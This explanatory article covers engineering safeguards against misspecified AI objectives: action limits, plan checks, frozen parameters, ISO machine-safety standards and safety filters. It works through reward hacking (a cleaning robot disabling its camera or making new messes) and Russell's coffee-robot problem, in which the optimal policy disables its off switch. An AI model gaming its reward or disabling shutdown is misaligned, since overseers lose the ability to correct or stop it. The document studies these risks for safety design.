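# Engineering safeguards against a wrongly specified AI objective: limiting actions, checking plans and stopping learning

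## A wrong objective and three engineering answers to it

Designers build or train many artificial intelligence (AI) systems to increase some quantity, called the system's objective, such as points in a game or clicks on a web page. An objective rarely covers everything its designers care about, so a system can do harm while scoring well. Many engineers answer that they can design such harm out, as they do with other machines. They propose to limit what the system can do, check each plan before the system carries it out, and stop the system from learning once people are using it. The debate over these proposals uses terms from robotics and machine learning, which can be introduced with an imaginary robot.

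### A robot that delivers coffee

The robot drives around an office, fills cups at a machine and hands them to people at their desks. Its designers give it one point for every cup it delivers and nothing for anything else.

A state describes the robot and its surroundings at one moment, including the robot's position and speed, the cup in its gripper and the people in the corridor. An action is a command the robot can carry out, such as turning left or opening the gripper, and the action space is the set of all such commands. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. A programmer can write the policy by hand, but in many recent robots it is a neural network whose parameters (its numerical settings) come from training. A trajectory is a sequence of states over time, such as the robot's path and speed from the coffee machine to a desk. A planner can compute one before the robot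 moves.

Most of this vocabulary belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a policy as the expected sum of the rewards it collects, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. The reward at the first step is r₀, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. "Expected" means averaged over chance events, such as a colleague stepping into the robot's way. An optimal policy is one whose value no other policy exceeds in any state. For the coffee robot, with γ set to 1, a policy's value is the average number of cups the robot delivers, and the optimal policy is the way of behaving that delivers the most.

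Training changes the system's parameters. Deployment is the use of the released system in a real office. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning robots, distinguishes the two by noting that during execution, new observations can change the robot's next action without changing its parameters. For example, a coffee robot can steer around an unfamiliar chair without learning in this sense. It may also store records, such as who sits where, and reuse them later with the same parameters.

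### What makes an objective wrong

An objective is misspecified when it omits or misstates something its designers care about. The coffee robot's objective omits nearly everything, including scalds, collisions and wet carpets. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines misspecification more exactly by distinguishing the true objective, which captures what developers want but which nobody observes directly, from the proxy reward they train on. The proxy is misspecified whenever it does not rank outcomes in the same order as the true objective. Suppose the robot delivers 40 cups on Monday and harms nobody, then delivers 41 on Tuesday but scalds the receptionist. The office prefers Monday's outcome, but the count of cups ranks Tuesday's higher, so the count is a misspecified proxy.

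More careful designers would add a penalty for scalds, but their objective would still be an approximation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a theoretical paper, assumes that the true reward is too complex to write down exactly. A neural network trained on people's choices and then used as the reward is also a proxy. Pan and colleagues proposed three types of proxy error in 2022, which *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) lists as misweighting, ontological and scope errors. The coffee robot's designers make a misweighting error if they penalise spills too lightly. They make an ontological error if they count dirty cups in the sink as a sign that people drank their coffee, because they are measuring a different thing from the one they want. They make a scope error if they record spills in the kitchen but ignore the corridor.

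A runaway system here is one that pursues its stated objective ever harder at the expense of whatever the objective omits. It can do this without escaping human control or acquiring a new goal. The problem can be hard to see at first. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* observes that early in training, a high proxy reward goes together with genuine quality. The coffee robot first raises its score by finding the right desk and keeping its grip on the cup, which the office also wants. Once it does both reliably, the remaining ways to raise its score may be to drive faster past people or to urge coffee on those who have already had three cups.

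In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) gave an early description of the problem in engineering terms. Their main example, a robot that cleans an office, is still used ten years later in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. Amodei and colleagues defined an accident as a case where designers have a task in mind but the system they build for it produces harmful and unexpected results, and they sorted accidents by where the design went wrong. In some cases, the objective is right but impractical to evaluate often. In others, the objective is right but the system behaves badly because its training data were poor or its model too simple. The remaining cases begin with a wrong objective, and the paper describes two ways designers arrive at one.

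One is the negative side effect. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path if that is the quickest route. The designers can add a penalty for breaking the vase. But a room holds many things a robot could damage, from electrical sockets to the walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could identify them all and penalise damage to each. Designers who reward one aspect of a large environment implicitly express indifference to the rest, and the robot may then cause a major disruption for a tiny gain on its task.

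The other is reward hacking, in which the system finds an easy way to get a high score that defeats the score's purpose. A cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess can switch off its camera. If it earns reward for each mess it cleans up, it can make new ones. If its designers notice that good cleaning uses a lot of bleach, and reward the use of bleach, it can pour the bleach down the drain.

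These are thought experiments, though Amodei and colleagues could already cite learning systems that exploited glitches to win video games. They deliberately left superintelligent machines out of the argument because they thought ordinary machine learning practice was enough to raise the problem. They also argued that general causes, such as a robot's partial view of its surroundings, make the right objective hard to choose, so not every wrong objective is merely the result of a designer's incompetence.

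### Russell's switch-off problem

The vase is in the way by chance, but Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued that a person with access to the off switch is in the way for a more systematic reason. He put this most compactly in September 2019, in a Facebook argument among well-known researchers that *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. The argument followed an opinion piece, "Don't Fear the Terminator", in which Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who then worked at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate. "Instrumental convergence" is the thesis that very different final goals favour the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on.

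Russell described a decision problem in which an agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person has "some probability, however small" of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the person. Russell said the optimal policy is to press the button. The same calculation applies in a milder version, where the button only disables the agent's own off switch.

Suppose the probability of being switched off is 1 per cent and a delivered cup is worth 1 point. If the robot leaves the switch alone, it delivers the cup in 99 runs out of 100, so that policy is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99. If it first disables the switch, without losing any points, it delivers every time, and that policy is worth 1. The optimal policy therefore disables the switch. The same holds for any switch-off probability p above zero, because disabling the switch gains p points on average. This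 result comes entirely from the reward for coffee, as the calculation contains no term for survival or power.

If pressing the button carries a penalty of c points, the robot gains by pressing it only when c is smaller than p, so in the example a penalty of 0.02 reverses the choice. Longer tasks require a larger penalty. Suppose the robot has 100 cups to deliver and before each one there is a 1 per cent chance that someone switches it off for good. It then delivers about 63 cups on average if it leaves the switch alone, and 100 if it disables the switch at the start, so a single penalty for pressing the button would have to exceed about 37 points to change the optimal policy.

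Zador asked who had decided that switching off the human was the optimal solution. He wrote that a real robot that attacked people would risk retaliation, and that an omnipotent one would have endless other ways to stay on, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that he had claimed optimality only for the problem as he had defined it, and that he also wanted to avoid a robot that nobody can ever switch off. Zador was not persuaded, and compared Russell's solution to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, which is correct but not the natural answer.

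### The engineers' reply

LeCun accepted that one can write down such a problem. He denied that competent people would build such a machine, and he gave five numbered reasons why the danger was manageable:

1. The robot's self-preservation ends with its task. Once it has brought the coffee, "You can turn it off."
2. One would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-intelligent and very powerful machine an open-ended objective without "some safeguard terms in the objective".
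3. One would have to be "rather incompetent" to leave out a mechanism for adding new terms later, when unforeseen bad behaviour appears. Education and laws do this for people.
4. Physics limits the power of even the most intelligent machine, and its size and needs leave it open to physical attack. A virus has almost no intelligence and can still kill a person.
5. A second machine that engineers design solely to neutralise the first will win every time, given similar computing resources, because "specialized machines always beat general ones".

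In the switch-off problem, the penalty c for pressing the button is a safeguard term of the kind LeCun described in his second reply. He thought such terms were easy to add, and compared Russell's worry to saying that cars without brakes will kill people: "Yes, but why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher in the exchange, also thought it odd to give a coffee robot the ability to kill but no priorities or guidelines "to constrain its freedom", but she added that aligning machines with human values was still a research challenge.

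Richard Mallah replied for the other side that there are too many caveats to add each one to an objective, and that people have strong incentives to sell AI before it is safe enough. LeCun had mentioned, as an example of healthy correction, that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as evidence that a company had already put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun found the story unremarkable. He argued that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives, and that they do. By the end, LeCun thought the two sides disagreed about the risk that someone might inadvertently build a system both powerful enough to threaten humanity and impossible to correct. Yoshua Bengio, a machine-learning researcher who moderated much of the discussion, suggested that LeCun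 and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent probability of solving the problem, but that Russell was not, because human survival was at stake.

The psychologist Steven Pinker stated the same engineering view earlier in 2019, in a letter defending his book *Enlightenment Now*. He was discussing a standard example of a misspecified objective, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns all the matter it can reach into them. He argued that nobody would build it, because nobody builds a complex technology to accomplish one thing regardless of all other consequences. "Even my Cuisinart has a safety guard", he wrote, comparing AI safeguards to the guards and interlocks that keep hands away from a food processor's moving blades. He said that people who warn of such machines first imagine a technology without obvious safeguards and then announce that it needs them.

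### Where the three remedies act

LeCun's second and third replies would change the objective, while the three remedies that engineers borrow from other machines leave it unchanged. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a review of robotic manipulation, says that explicit constraints can block some unsafe actions but do not determine what the objective rewards.

**Limiting actions.** Engineers remove or cap dangerous commands in the action space so that the policy cannot select them, whatever it has learned. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) describes the aim as an action space in which "any action that a learned policy can take is safe". For the coffee robot, this could mean a top speed of walking pace and an off switch that none of its commands can affect. In Russell's problem, limiting actions removes the button, and the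 best remaining policy is worth 0.99.

**Checking plans.** Before the motors move, a component outside the policy predicts the result of the policy's proposed plan. It lets the plan run only if that result meets a specification, which is an explicit statement of what counts as safe. If the coffee robot's planned trajectory would carry a hot cup through a spot where someone is standing, the check rejects it and the robot needs another route. Amodei and colleagues described a related method for a flying robot, in which engineers mark out a region of states they know to be safe and use a model to predict whether the next action would take the robot outside it. Gao and colleagues distinguish such checks on whole plans from filters that act on each command at run time, since a person may step into the corridor after the plan has passed.

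**Stopping learning.** Engineers freeze the system's parameters at release. This prevents later changes to the policy, so people use the one the engineers tested. In the 2019 debate, LeCun described the systems of the time in similar terms, though he was not proposing a rule. He wrote that essentially all of them were "trained *in advance*" to optimise an objective and then carried out the task without regard to that objective, so they could not spontaneously depart from their original behaviour. A frozen coffee robot still delivers cups, but the points it would earn by disabling its off switch no longer change its parameters. Its engineers can still train a new version on recorded deliveries and test it before installing it.

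## How industrial machines are kept from injuring people

The safety guard on Steven Pinker's food processor comes from a field with written standards. The most general is ISO 12100, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for machines with powered moving parts. The October 2025 draft of its second edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), sets out how designers should find the ways a machine could hurt someone and in what order to deal with them. Two other standards add detail for robots. ISO 13849 covers the parts of a control system that protect people, and ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, including those that work beside people without a fence.

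The draft defines harm as physical injury or damage to health. It does not cover damage to property, animals or the environment, so if a robot broke the vase that Amodei and colleagues imagined in its path, that would not count as harm.

### Finding the hazards

An industrial robot usually works in a cell, which consists of the robot arm and the tools, conveyors and fences around it. Suppose the arm in one cell lifts 20-kilogram boxes off a conveyor and stacks them on a pallet. A worker comes every ten minutes to take the full pallet away.

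A hazard is a potential source of harm. In this cell the hazards include the moving arm, a box that could slip from the gripper and the mains voltage in the control cabinet. Risk combines the severity of a possible harm with its probability. ISO bases the probability on how much time people spend near the hazard, how likely a hazardous event is (such as the gripper dropping a box) and how well a person could avoid the harm. A slow arm in plain view may carry less risk than a fast one of the same weight because the worker has time to step aside.

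Risk assessment is the procedure for finding hazards and judging the risk of each. The designer first sets the limits of the machine, which are what it is for, who will be near it, how far its arm reaches and how long its parts should last. The designer then lists the hazards for every phase of the machine's life, from installation to scrapping, and for every task people do around it, including clearing jams and cleaning the gripper as well as normal production. For each hazard, the designer estimates the risk and decides whether to reduce it. Numerical data are often lacking, so many estimates are qualitative, and ISO advises designers to put their effort into reducing risks rather than measuring them with absolute precision.

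The assessment must include misuse that a designer can readily predict, such as a worker reaching in to free a jammed box because that is quicker than stopping the cell. It excludes illegal misuse and behaviour that nobody could readily predict, but designers must still consider cyberattacks that could affect safety.

Designers can reduce only the risks they have identified. To help them, the draft includes tables of typical hazards and an instruction to consult the accident history of similar machines. The task is also narrower because a machine, as the standard defines it, has a specific application. The designer of the stacking cell, for example, knows roughly what the arm will handle and where it will stand.

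### Design first, then guards, then warnings

When a risk is too high, ISO requires designers to apply three kinds of measure in a fixed order.

1. **Inherently safe design** removes the hazard or reduces its risk through the machine's own shape, speed, weight or layout. The designer of the stacking cell could place the arm well away from a roof pillar, so that it cannot crush anyone against it. A second conveyor could carry full pallets out of the cell, so that the worker no longer has to go in.
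2. **Safeguarding** protects people from the hazards that remain. The designer could put a fence around the arm and fit the gate with a switch that stops the arm when the gate opens.
3. **Information for use** tells people about the risks that are left. The cell gets a warning sign, a handbook and a procedure for cutting the power before anyone goes in to repair it.

The order matters because the measures differ in how easily they fail. A wide gap between the arm and the pillar stays wide whatever the control program does, even if the worker hasn't read the handbook. A gate switch can break, users sometimes disable safeguards that slow them down, and people may ignore a sign. An earlier edition of the standard (ISO, 2003) gave this reason for putting design first, citing experience that even well-designed safeguards fail or get bypassed.

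Only the first step can eliminate a hazard. A fence keeps people away from a dangerous arm, but the arm is just as dangerous to anyone who gets inside. For the same reason, designers may not substitute a warning for a guard they could have fitted, or rely on training where a design change or a guard is practicable.

After each step, the designer checks whether the risk is now low enough and whether the new measure has created another hazard. A fenced area large enough to walk into can hide a worker from a colleague who is about to restart the arm. Some risk always remains, and ISO asks designers to reduce it to a tolerable level, one that society currently accepts and that at least meets the law. When aims conflict, the machine's safety comes first, followed by its ability to do its job, and then ease of use and cost.

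In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) describes the same method in *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, part of its technical manual for inspectors. OSHA gives the main responsibility to the robot's manufacturer and to the integrator, the firm that combines the robot with tools and fences to make a working cell. The employer comes last and provides training, supervision and protective equipment.

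### Interlocks, light curtains and emergency stops

An interlock is a device that prevents dangerous machine functions under specified conditions, generally for as long as a guard is open. On the stacking cell, the gate's interlock keeps the arm from starting while the gate is open and triggers a stop if someone opens the gate while the arm is moving. If the arm takes several seconds to stop, the designer can add a lock that holds the gate shut until the danger has passed. After someone closes an ordinary interlocked gate, the arm still needs a separate command to restart.

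A light curtain does a similar job without a gate. An emitter sends beams of light across an opening to a receiver, and when a person or an object interrupts a beam, the device signals the control system to stop the machine. It suits an opening that people use often, because nobody has to open or close anything. People tend to leave off a guard that they have to remove many times a day, and ISO tells designers to choose an interlocked guard or a sensor in such places. A light curtain can't contain a flying box, however, and because it doesn't hold people back either, it has to stand far enough from the arm for the arm to stop before anyone reaches it.

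A person triggers an emergency stop with a single action, usually by pressing a large button. It works only if somebody notices the danger and can reach the button, so it supplements guards and interlocks. The stop command stays in force until a person resets it at the same place. Resetting it allows the machine to be restarted but does not start it. The stop must not create new hazards. If cutting the power would make a gripper drop a box, for example, the designer needs a gripper that holds on without power.

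Repair and programming need different safeguards, because workers may have to stand inside the fence while the arm can move. For these tasks, ISO requires a separate control mode that disables all the others. The arm then moves only while the worker keeps a control pressed, and only under conditions that reduce risk, such as low speed. OSHA gives a limit of 250 millimetres per second for a robot that a worker is programming from close by.

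### Why safety functions stand apart from the control program

Stopping the arm when the gate opens is a safety function, meaning one whose failure could immediately increase the risk of injury. Finding the next box on the conveyor is an ordinary function, and if it fails, the cell stacks fewer boxes.

A chain of parts carries out each safety function. In the stacking cell, a switch detects that the gate is open, a logic unit processes the signal, and contacts cut the power to the motors. Engineers specify, build and test this chain separately from the program that stacks boxes, even when the two share some hardware. In its guide to ISO 13849, the Institute for Occupational Safety and Health of the German Social Accident Insurance (IFA, 2017) explains that a safety function may be part of the machine's normal control system or use added components, and that the parts involved must meet the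 standard in either case.

Safety functions are treated separately from the ordinary program partly because that program may itself be the source of danger. Robot programs are often complex, and OSHA notes that some movements happen so rarely that workers do not expect them. One program can also call another that runs at a different speed. If the program that moves the arm were also the only thing that could stop it, a single fault could both send the arm towards a worker and disable the stop.

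The other reason is that integrators change the stacking program whenever the boxes change, and proving it safe each time would be impractical. The rule that the arm stops when the gate opens is short, rarely changes and is easy to test thoroughly. Engineers can therefore apply ordinary quality control to the large program and much stricter requirements to the small part that people's safety depends on.

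Engineers must specify that small part in detail. The German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV) summarises the 2023 changes to ISO 13849-1 in *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023). For each safety function, engineers must now state what triggers it, how the machine must react and how long the reaction may take. They must also state what happens if the power fails, which function takes priority when two conflict, and under what conditions the machine may start again. Someone has to review this specification before the design work begins.

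A safety function can fail in two broad ways. Random hardware failures occur when parts wear out or break, as when the contacts of a relay weld together. Systematic faults, such as a programming error or an undersized part, have been in the system since its design. IFA reports that software accounts for a large proportion of these systematic faults. Engineers can estimate the rate of random failures from component data, but they deal with systematic faults mainly through reviews, tests and careful working methods.

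IFA points out that these parts can reduce risk only if engineers defined the safety function correctly from the outset. A perfectly reliable gate switch does not protect a worker who climbs in along the conveyor. The separate safety system therefore does not remove the problem of incomplete specification, but it confines the problem to a few short statements that several people can check.

### Failure rates and performance levels

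ISO 13849 rates the reliability of each safety function at one of five performance levels, from a (lowest) to e (highest). The designer first determines the level a function needs by asking whether the injury would be irreversible, as with a lost limb, whether people are in the danger zone often or for long, and whether they could still get out of the way. In the stacking cell, the injury could be fatal and the worker comes every ten minutes, so the function that stops the arm needs a high level.

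The designer then works out which level the planned parts will achieve, and improves them if that level is too low. The level depends on how long the components last, whether a second channel takes over when the first fails, and how many faults the system detects by testing itself. Two switches on the gate are better than one because the second can still stop the arm if the first sticks, and the logic unit can block a restart when their signals disagree. But dirt or heat might disable both switches together, which engineers call a common cause failure. For designs that depend on two channels or self-tests, the standard assigns points to countermeasures against such failures, and the system must score at least 65 out of 100.

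Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. A dangerous failure is one that leaves the safety function unable to protect people. *PL (Performance Level)*, a page by the light-curtain supplier Keyence, lists the ranges from the 2006 edition. The 2023 edition calls the measure an average frequency instead of a probability, but DGUV says this change has no technical effect. The right-hand column converts each range into the average time between dangerous failures for a function in use day and night.

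| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

These times are averages over many machines, and no single switch will last a thousand years. A company that runs 1,000 cells around the clock, each with one safety function at level d, should expect about one to nine dangerous failures a year in total. Most would injure nobody. A broken gate switch, for example, leads to an injury only if someone opens the gate, relying on the switch to stop the machine, before the system or an inspector has found the fault.

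The calculation works best for parts with a known history, such as switches and valves. The 2023 edition has a new section on safety-related software, but DGUV reports that it contains no specific requirements for software that uses AI. An engineer who wants to use a neural network to detect people near a robot therefore has to develop much of the safety argument without specific requirements to follow.

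In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) describe a system that uses two cameras and learned models to estimate where a person is and where each joint of the body could be a moment later. They aimed for level d, the usual target for robots that work alongside people. Under their test conditions, they put the rate of dangerous failures at no more than 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, with 99.999 per cent confidence, which is just under the level d limit of 10⁻⁶.

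The margin is small and assumes that a person spends 2.3 minutes of each hour in the robot's workspace. If people stayed 10% longer and failures rose in proportion, the rate would exceed the limit. The result also holds only for people who move like those in the test data. Thumm and colleagues call the result necessary but not sufficient for level d, which also requires protection against systematic faults.

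### Sharing a space with a robot

Fences keep people and robots apart, but some work needs both in the same place, for example when a worker fits a cable while a robot holds the heavy part. ISO 10218, whose latest edition dates from 2025, allows several arrangements for such work.

The simplest safeguard uses sensors to monitor a fixed zone around the robot and keeps the robot still while anyone is inside. This is easy to check, but it can waste a lot of time. Such systems treat every object in the zone as a person, so a misplaced trolley will also stop production.

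In speed and separation monitoring, the robot may keep moving as long as it can stop before a person reaches it. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024), which uses the final draft of the standard's second part, reports that factories usually implement this method with a light curtain around the robot's workspace. If sensors measure the person's position continuously, the robot can work closer to people and resume as soon as they have moved far enough away.

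Power and force limiting allows a robot to touch a person while it is moving, provided that the force, pressure or energy of the contact stays below limits that depend on the part of the body. Because contact could happen at any moment, most of these systems run slowly even when nobody is close. Thumm and colleagues' 2024 paper describes how some researchers combine the two methods, so that the robot moves fast when people are far away and slows to a permitted contact speed when they come near.

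A robot that must stop before contact needs working brakes and sensors that reliably detect people. A robot with power and force limiting can be safe without detecting where people are, but only if its speed, weight and shape suit every contact that could occur. For example, a gripper holding a knife needs very different limits from a blunt one.

### Working out the separation distance

For speed and separation monitoring, engineers need to know how close a person may come before the robot must begin to stop. They assume the worst case, in which the person walks straight towards the robot while it moves straight towards them.

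Let the person's speed be v_h and the robot's speed v_r. The reaction time t_r runs from the moment the person reaches the critical distance to the moment the brakes begin to act, and t_b is the braking time. C is an allowance for things like errors in the measured positions. If the robot slows at a constant rate, the smallest safe distance is

S = v_h × (t_r + t_b) + v_r × t_r + ½ × v_r × t_b + C

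The first term is the distance the person covers before the robot stops, the second is the distance the robot travels before its brakes act, and the third is the robot's braking distance. The third term contains the factor ½ because a robot that slows steadily from v_r to zero averages half of v_r.

A robot might move at 1 metre per second, react in 0.1 seconds and brake in 0.4 seconds, with allowances of 0.3 metres. The 2024 paper by Thumm and colleagues gives 1.6 metres per second as an example of the highest speed to assume for a person. Their 2026 paper uses 2.0 metres per second, which it attributes to another standard, ISO 13855.

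| Part of the distance | Person at 1.6 m/s | Person at 2.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement over 0.5 s | 0.8 m | 1.0 m |
| Robot's movement before braking, over 0.1 s | 0.1 m | 0.1 m |
| Robot's movement while braking, over 0.4 s | 0.2 m | 0.2 m |
| Allowances | 0.3 m | 0.3 m |
| Smallest safe distance | 1.4 m | 1.6 m |

The person's movement makes up more than half of both totals, so the time the robot takes to stop matters more than the distance it travels while stopping. A camera system that needs an extra 0.1 seconds to process its images adds 0.26 metres at the lower walking speed, because both the person and the robot keep moving during that time. People can come much closer if the robot slows down in advance. At 0.25 metres per second, with the same braking force, this robot stops in 0.1 seconds once the brakes act, and the required distance falls to about 0.66 metres.

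The calculated distance is only as accurate as the figures used. If someone runs at 4 metres per second, the robot would need 2.6 metres, and a system set to 1.4 metres would react too late. If worn brakes take 0.6 seconds to stop the robot instead of 0.4, again slowing it at a constant rate, the distance grows from 1.4 to about 1.8 metres. OSHA therefore advises employers to keep checking how well a robot stops and whether its safety distances are still right after the cell has passed its first inspection.

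The formula does not depend on the robot's task or the reason for its movement, so it applies to both a hand-written program and a learned policy with a badly chosen reward, as long as the robot never exceeds the assumed speed and the policy cannot interfere with the sensors, the logic or the brakes.

### What the accident record shows

OSHA cites studies from Sweden and Japan that found many robot accidents happen outside normal operation, when workers are installing, testing, programming or repairing the robot. Workers may then be within reach of the arm, and some of the usual safeguards may be off.

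The finding helps designers decide where to look for hazards, but it does not measure how dangerous robots are. OSHA gives no accident counts for either country, and an injury rate would also require the hours that people spent near robots, which may differ greatly between production and repair. ISO warns designers not to infer a low risk from few or no accidents, so a clean record at one factory is weak evidence of safety.

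In one of OSHA's example accidents, a worker cleaned the reflector of a light sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor sent a signal, the robot resumed its programmed path and the arm struck the worker. In another, a maintenance worker was servicing an assembly robot when a colleague accidentally tripped the power switch, and the arm struck the worker's hand. A lock on the switch would have prevented this. In a third, a robot hit its programmer while making a movement the programmer did not expect. OSHA lists missing safeguards, poor positioning and workers' unfamiliarity with the program among the possible causes, but no software error. In at least the first and third cases, the robot was following its program.

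OSHA's *Robotics* refers to an accident investigation that the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health published in December 1984. A worker had entered a robot's working range to do maintenance, and the robot pinned the worker between its back end and a steel "safety pole". The technical manual describes what appears to be the same accident and says the robot was in automatic operation at the time.

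In its manual, OSHA names inadequate guarding around the robot as a possible cause, because a worker could walk in without triggering a stop. In that case, the site lacked a safeguard such as an interlocked gate, which is the second step in ISO's order. OSHA also blames the position of the pole, which created a place where the robot could crush someone. That was a layout fault, which falls under the first step. If the pole had been elsewhere, the robot might still have struck the worker but could not have pinned the worker there.

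## Limiting what a controller may do

A fence protects people from a robot arm no matter what program moves the arm, and engineers have tried to build similar limits for machines that learn. A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into commands. The coffee robot's controller is its learned policy, and the designers want to rule out some commands even when those commands would earn more reward for cups.

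### Penalties, budgets and hard limits

The simplest way to discourage scalds is to subtract points for them. Like the penalty for pressing Russell's button, this works only if the robot loses more than it gains. Suppose the coffee robot loses 10 points per scald, and hurrying lets it deliver 42 cups a day instead of 40, with one scald in every 10,000 deliveries. Hurrying then earns 2 extra points a day and loses 0.042 on average, so the optimal policy is to hurry. Only a penalty above about 476 points would change that, and the designers could calculate this figure only if they already knew how often hurrying causes a scald.

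A penalty can also fail when no reward outweighs it, because training is imperfect. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained an agent to play Pong and penalised it for moving its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. The penalty was 46 points larger than the best score the agent reached without it. The agent learned to avoid the zone most of the time but never stopped entering it completely. This was due to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it learned earlier as it trains on new data. Once the agent rarely entered the zone, it gradually forgot the penalty and had to enter again to relearn it. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of making a forbidden move kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten.

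Designers can instead cap the average amount of harm. Training then searches for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected harm stays within a budget. If the coffee robot's budget is one scald per 10,000 deliveries, the hurrying policy meets it, but the robot still scalds somebody about every 238 days. The robot could also stay within the budget by driving carefully past nine desks and scalding the person at the tenth far more often. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) object to such budgets for safety-critical systems in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* because the budgets permit rare but catastrophic failures in single runs.

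Oh and colleagues instead require that the system avoid failure states with probability 1. They enforce this with a safety filter, a component outside the policy that checks each proposed action and passes, alters or blocks it before the machine carries it out. A filter could hold the coffee robot to walking pace whenever it carries a full cup. Even if the reward gave a million points for speeding and the policy proposed full speed at every step, the filter would still hold the robot to that pace.

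Penalties and budgets influence which policy training produces, so their effect depends on the rest of the objective and on how well the training went. A filter acts after the policy has chosen an action. Oh and colleagues proved that a filtered system stays within its safe states for any sequence of policies that any learning algorithm produces, including policies trained on a badly wrong reward. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) also places its filter outside the learning rule, so engineers can use any learning algorithm.

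The proof assumes that the system starts in a safe state, that its environment follows the same rules throughout, and that the filter makes no mistakes. The policy must also be unable to change the filter. A hard limit holds whatever the objective rewards, but only under these conditions.

### Which actions count as safe

A filter that rejected only actions that cause immediate harm would act too late. Suppose the coffee robot is 1 metre from the top of a staircase, moving towards it at 2.1 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by 2 metres per second every second. No harm has occurred yet, but the robot needs 1.1 metres to stop, so it will go over the edge. The filter had to block the robot's actions while it could still stop in time.

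The safe action set for a given state therefore contains the actions after which the system can still stay safe. To define it exactly, let Ω (omega) be the largest set of harmless states within which the system can remain forever if it acts correctly. Then

A_safe(s) = {a : every state that can follow action a in state s lies in Ω}

If the robot starts in Ω and takes an action from this set, its next state is also in Ω, where at least one safe action is available. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the robot never reaches a harmful state.

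Engineers can rarely compute the whole set of safe actions. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey and benchmark by Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), distinguishes the actions that are safe from the smaller set that a filter can verify as safe. A sound filter may reject a safe action, but it never accepts an unsafe one. For example, a filter that assumes people may step into the robot's path at any moment will slow the robot even when everyone in the corridor is standing still.

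Rejecting too many actions makes the robot useless, like the car in Krasowski and colleagues' example that stands at the side of the road forever. Being less restrictive takes more computation. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, a precise technique for finding Ω, becomes impractical for systems with more than about four state variables. The coffee robot's position, heading and speed already use four, so including a person in the corridor would exceed that limit. Other techniques handle more variables but approximate the shape of the safe set.

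All of these methods need a model of how the machine and its surroundings behave, including the largest errors and disturbances to expect. They also need measurements of the current state that are accurate to within a known margin. If the robot's camera misses the staircase, the filter will allow the action that takes the robot over the edge.

### Stopping distance and control barrier functions

A robot moving at speed v that brakes at a rate b travels v²/(2b) before it stops. If it brakes at 2 m/s² with no delay, it can stop within a distance d only if v²/4 is no more than d, so its speed must not exceed 2√d. The robot may therefore move at up to 2 metres per second when it is 1 metre from the stairs, but only up to 1 metre per second when it is 0.25 metres away.

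A control barrier function turns a limit on states, such as staying off the stairs, into a limit on commands. It assigns each state a number h that is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it is not. For the robot and the stairs, a suitable choice is

h = d − v²/4

which is the distance that would remain if the robot braked fully from now on. The filter then accepts a command only if

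rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function that equals zero when h is zero. The margin h may shrink quickly while it is large, must shrink more slowly as it gets smaller, and may not shrink at all once it reaches zero.

The simplest choice lets h fall each second by no more than its current value. The condition then becomes a ≤ 2h/v − 2, where a is the robot's acceleration towards the stairs and negative values mean braking. For a robot moving at 2 metres per second, this gives the following limits.

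| Distance to the stairs | Margin h | What the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 3 m | Speeding up by at most 1 m/s² |
| 3 m | 2 m | Keeping the same speed |
| 2 m | 1 m | Braking by at least 1 m/s² |
| 1 m | 0 m | Full braking, 2 m/s² |

The robot slows down gradually instead of braking hard at the last moment. If the policy already brakes enough, the filter changes nothing.

Like the separation distance for robot arms, the limit is unsafe if the brakes are slower or weaker than assumed. For example, if spilled coffee on the floor halves the braking to 1 m/s², a robot moving at 2 m/s needs 2 metres to stop. Engineers can allow for such errors by building the largest expected disturbance into the condition, but this also makes the robot more cautious on a dry floor.

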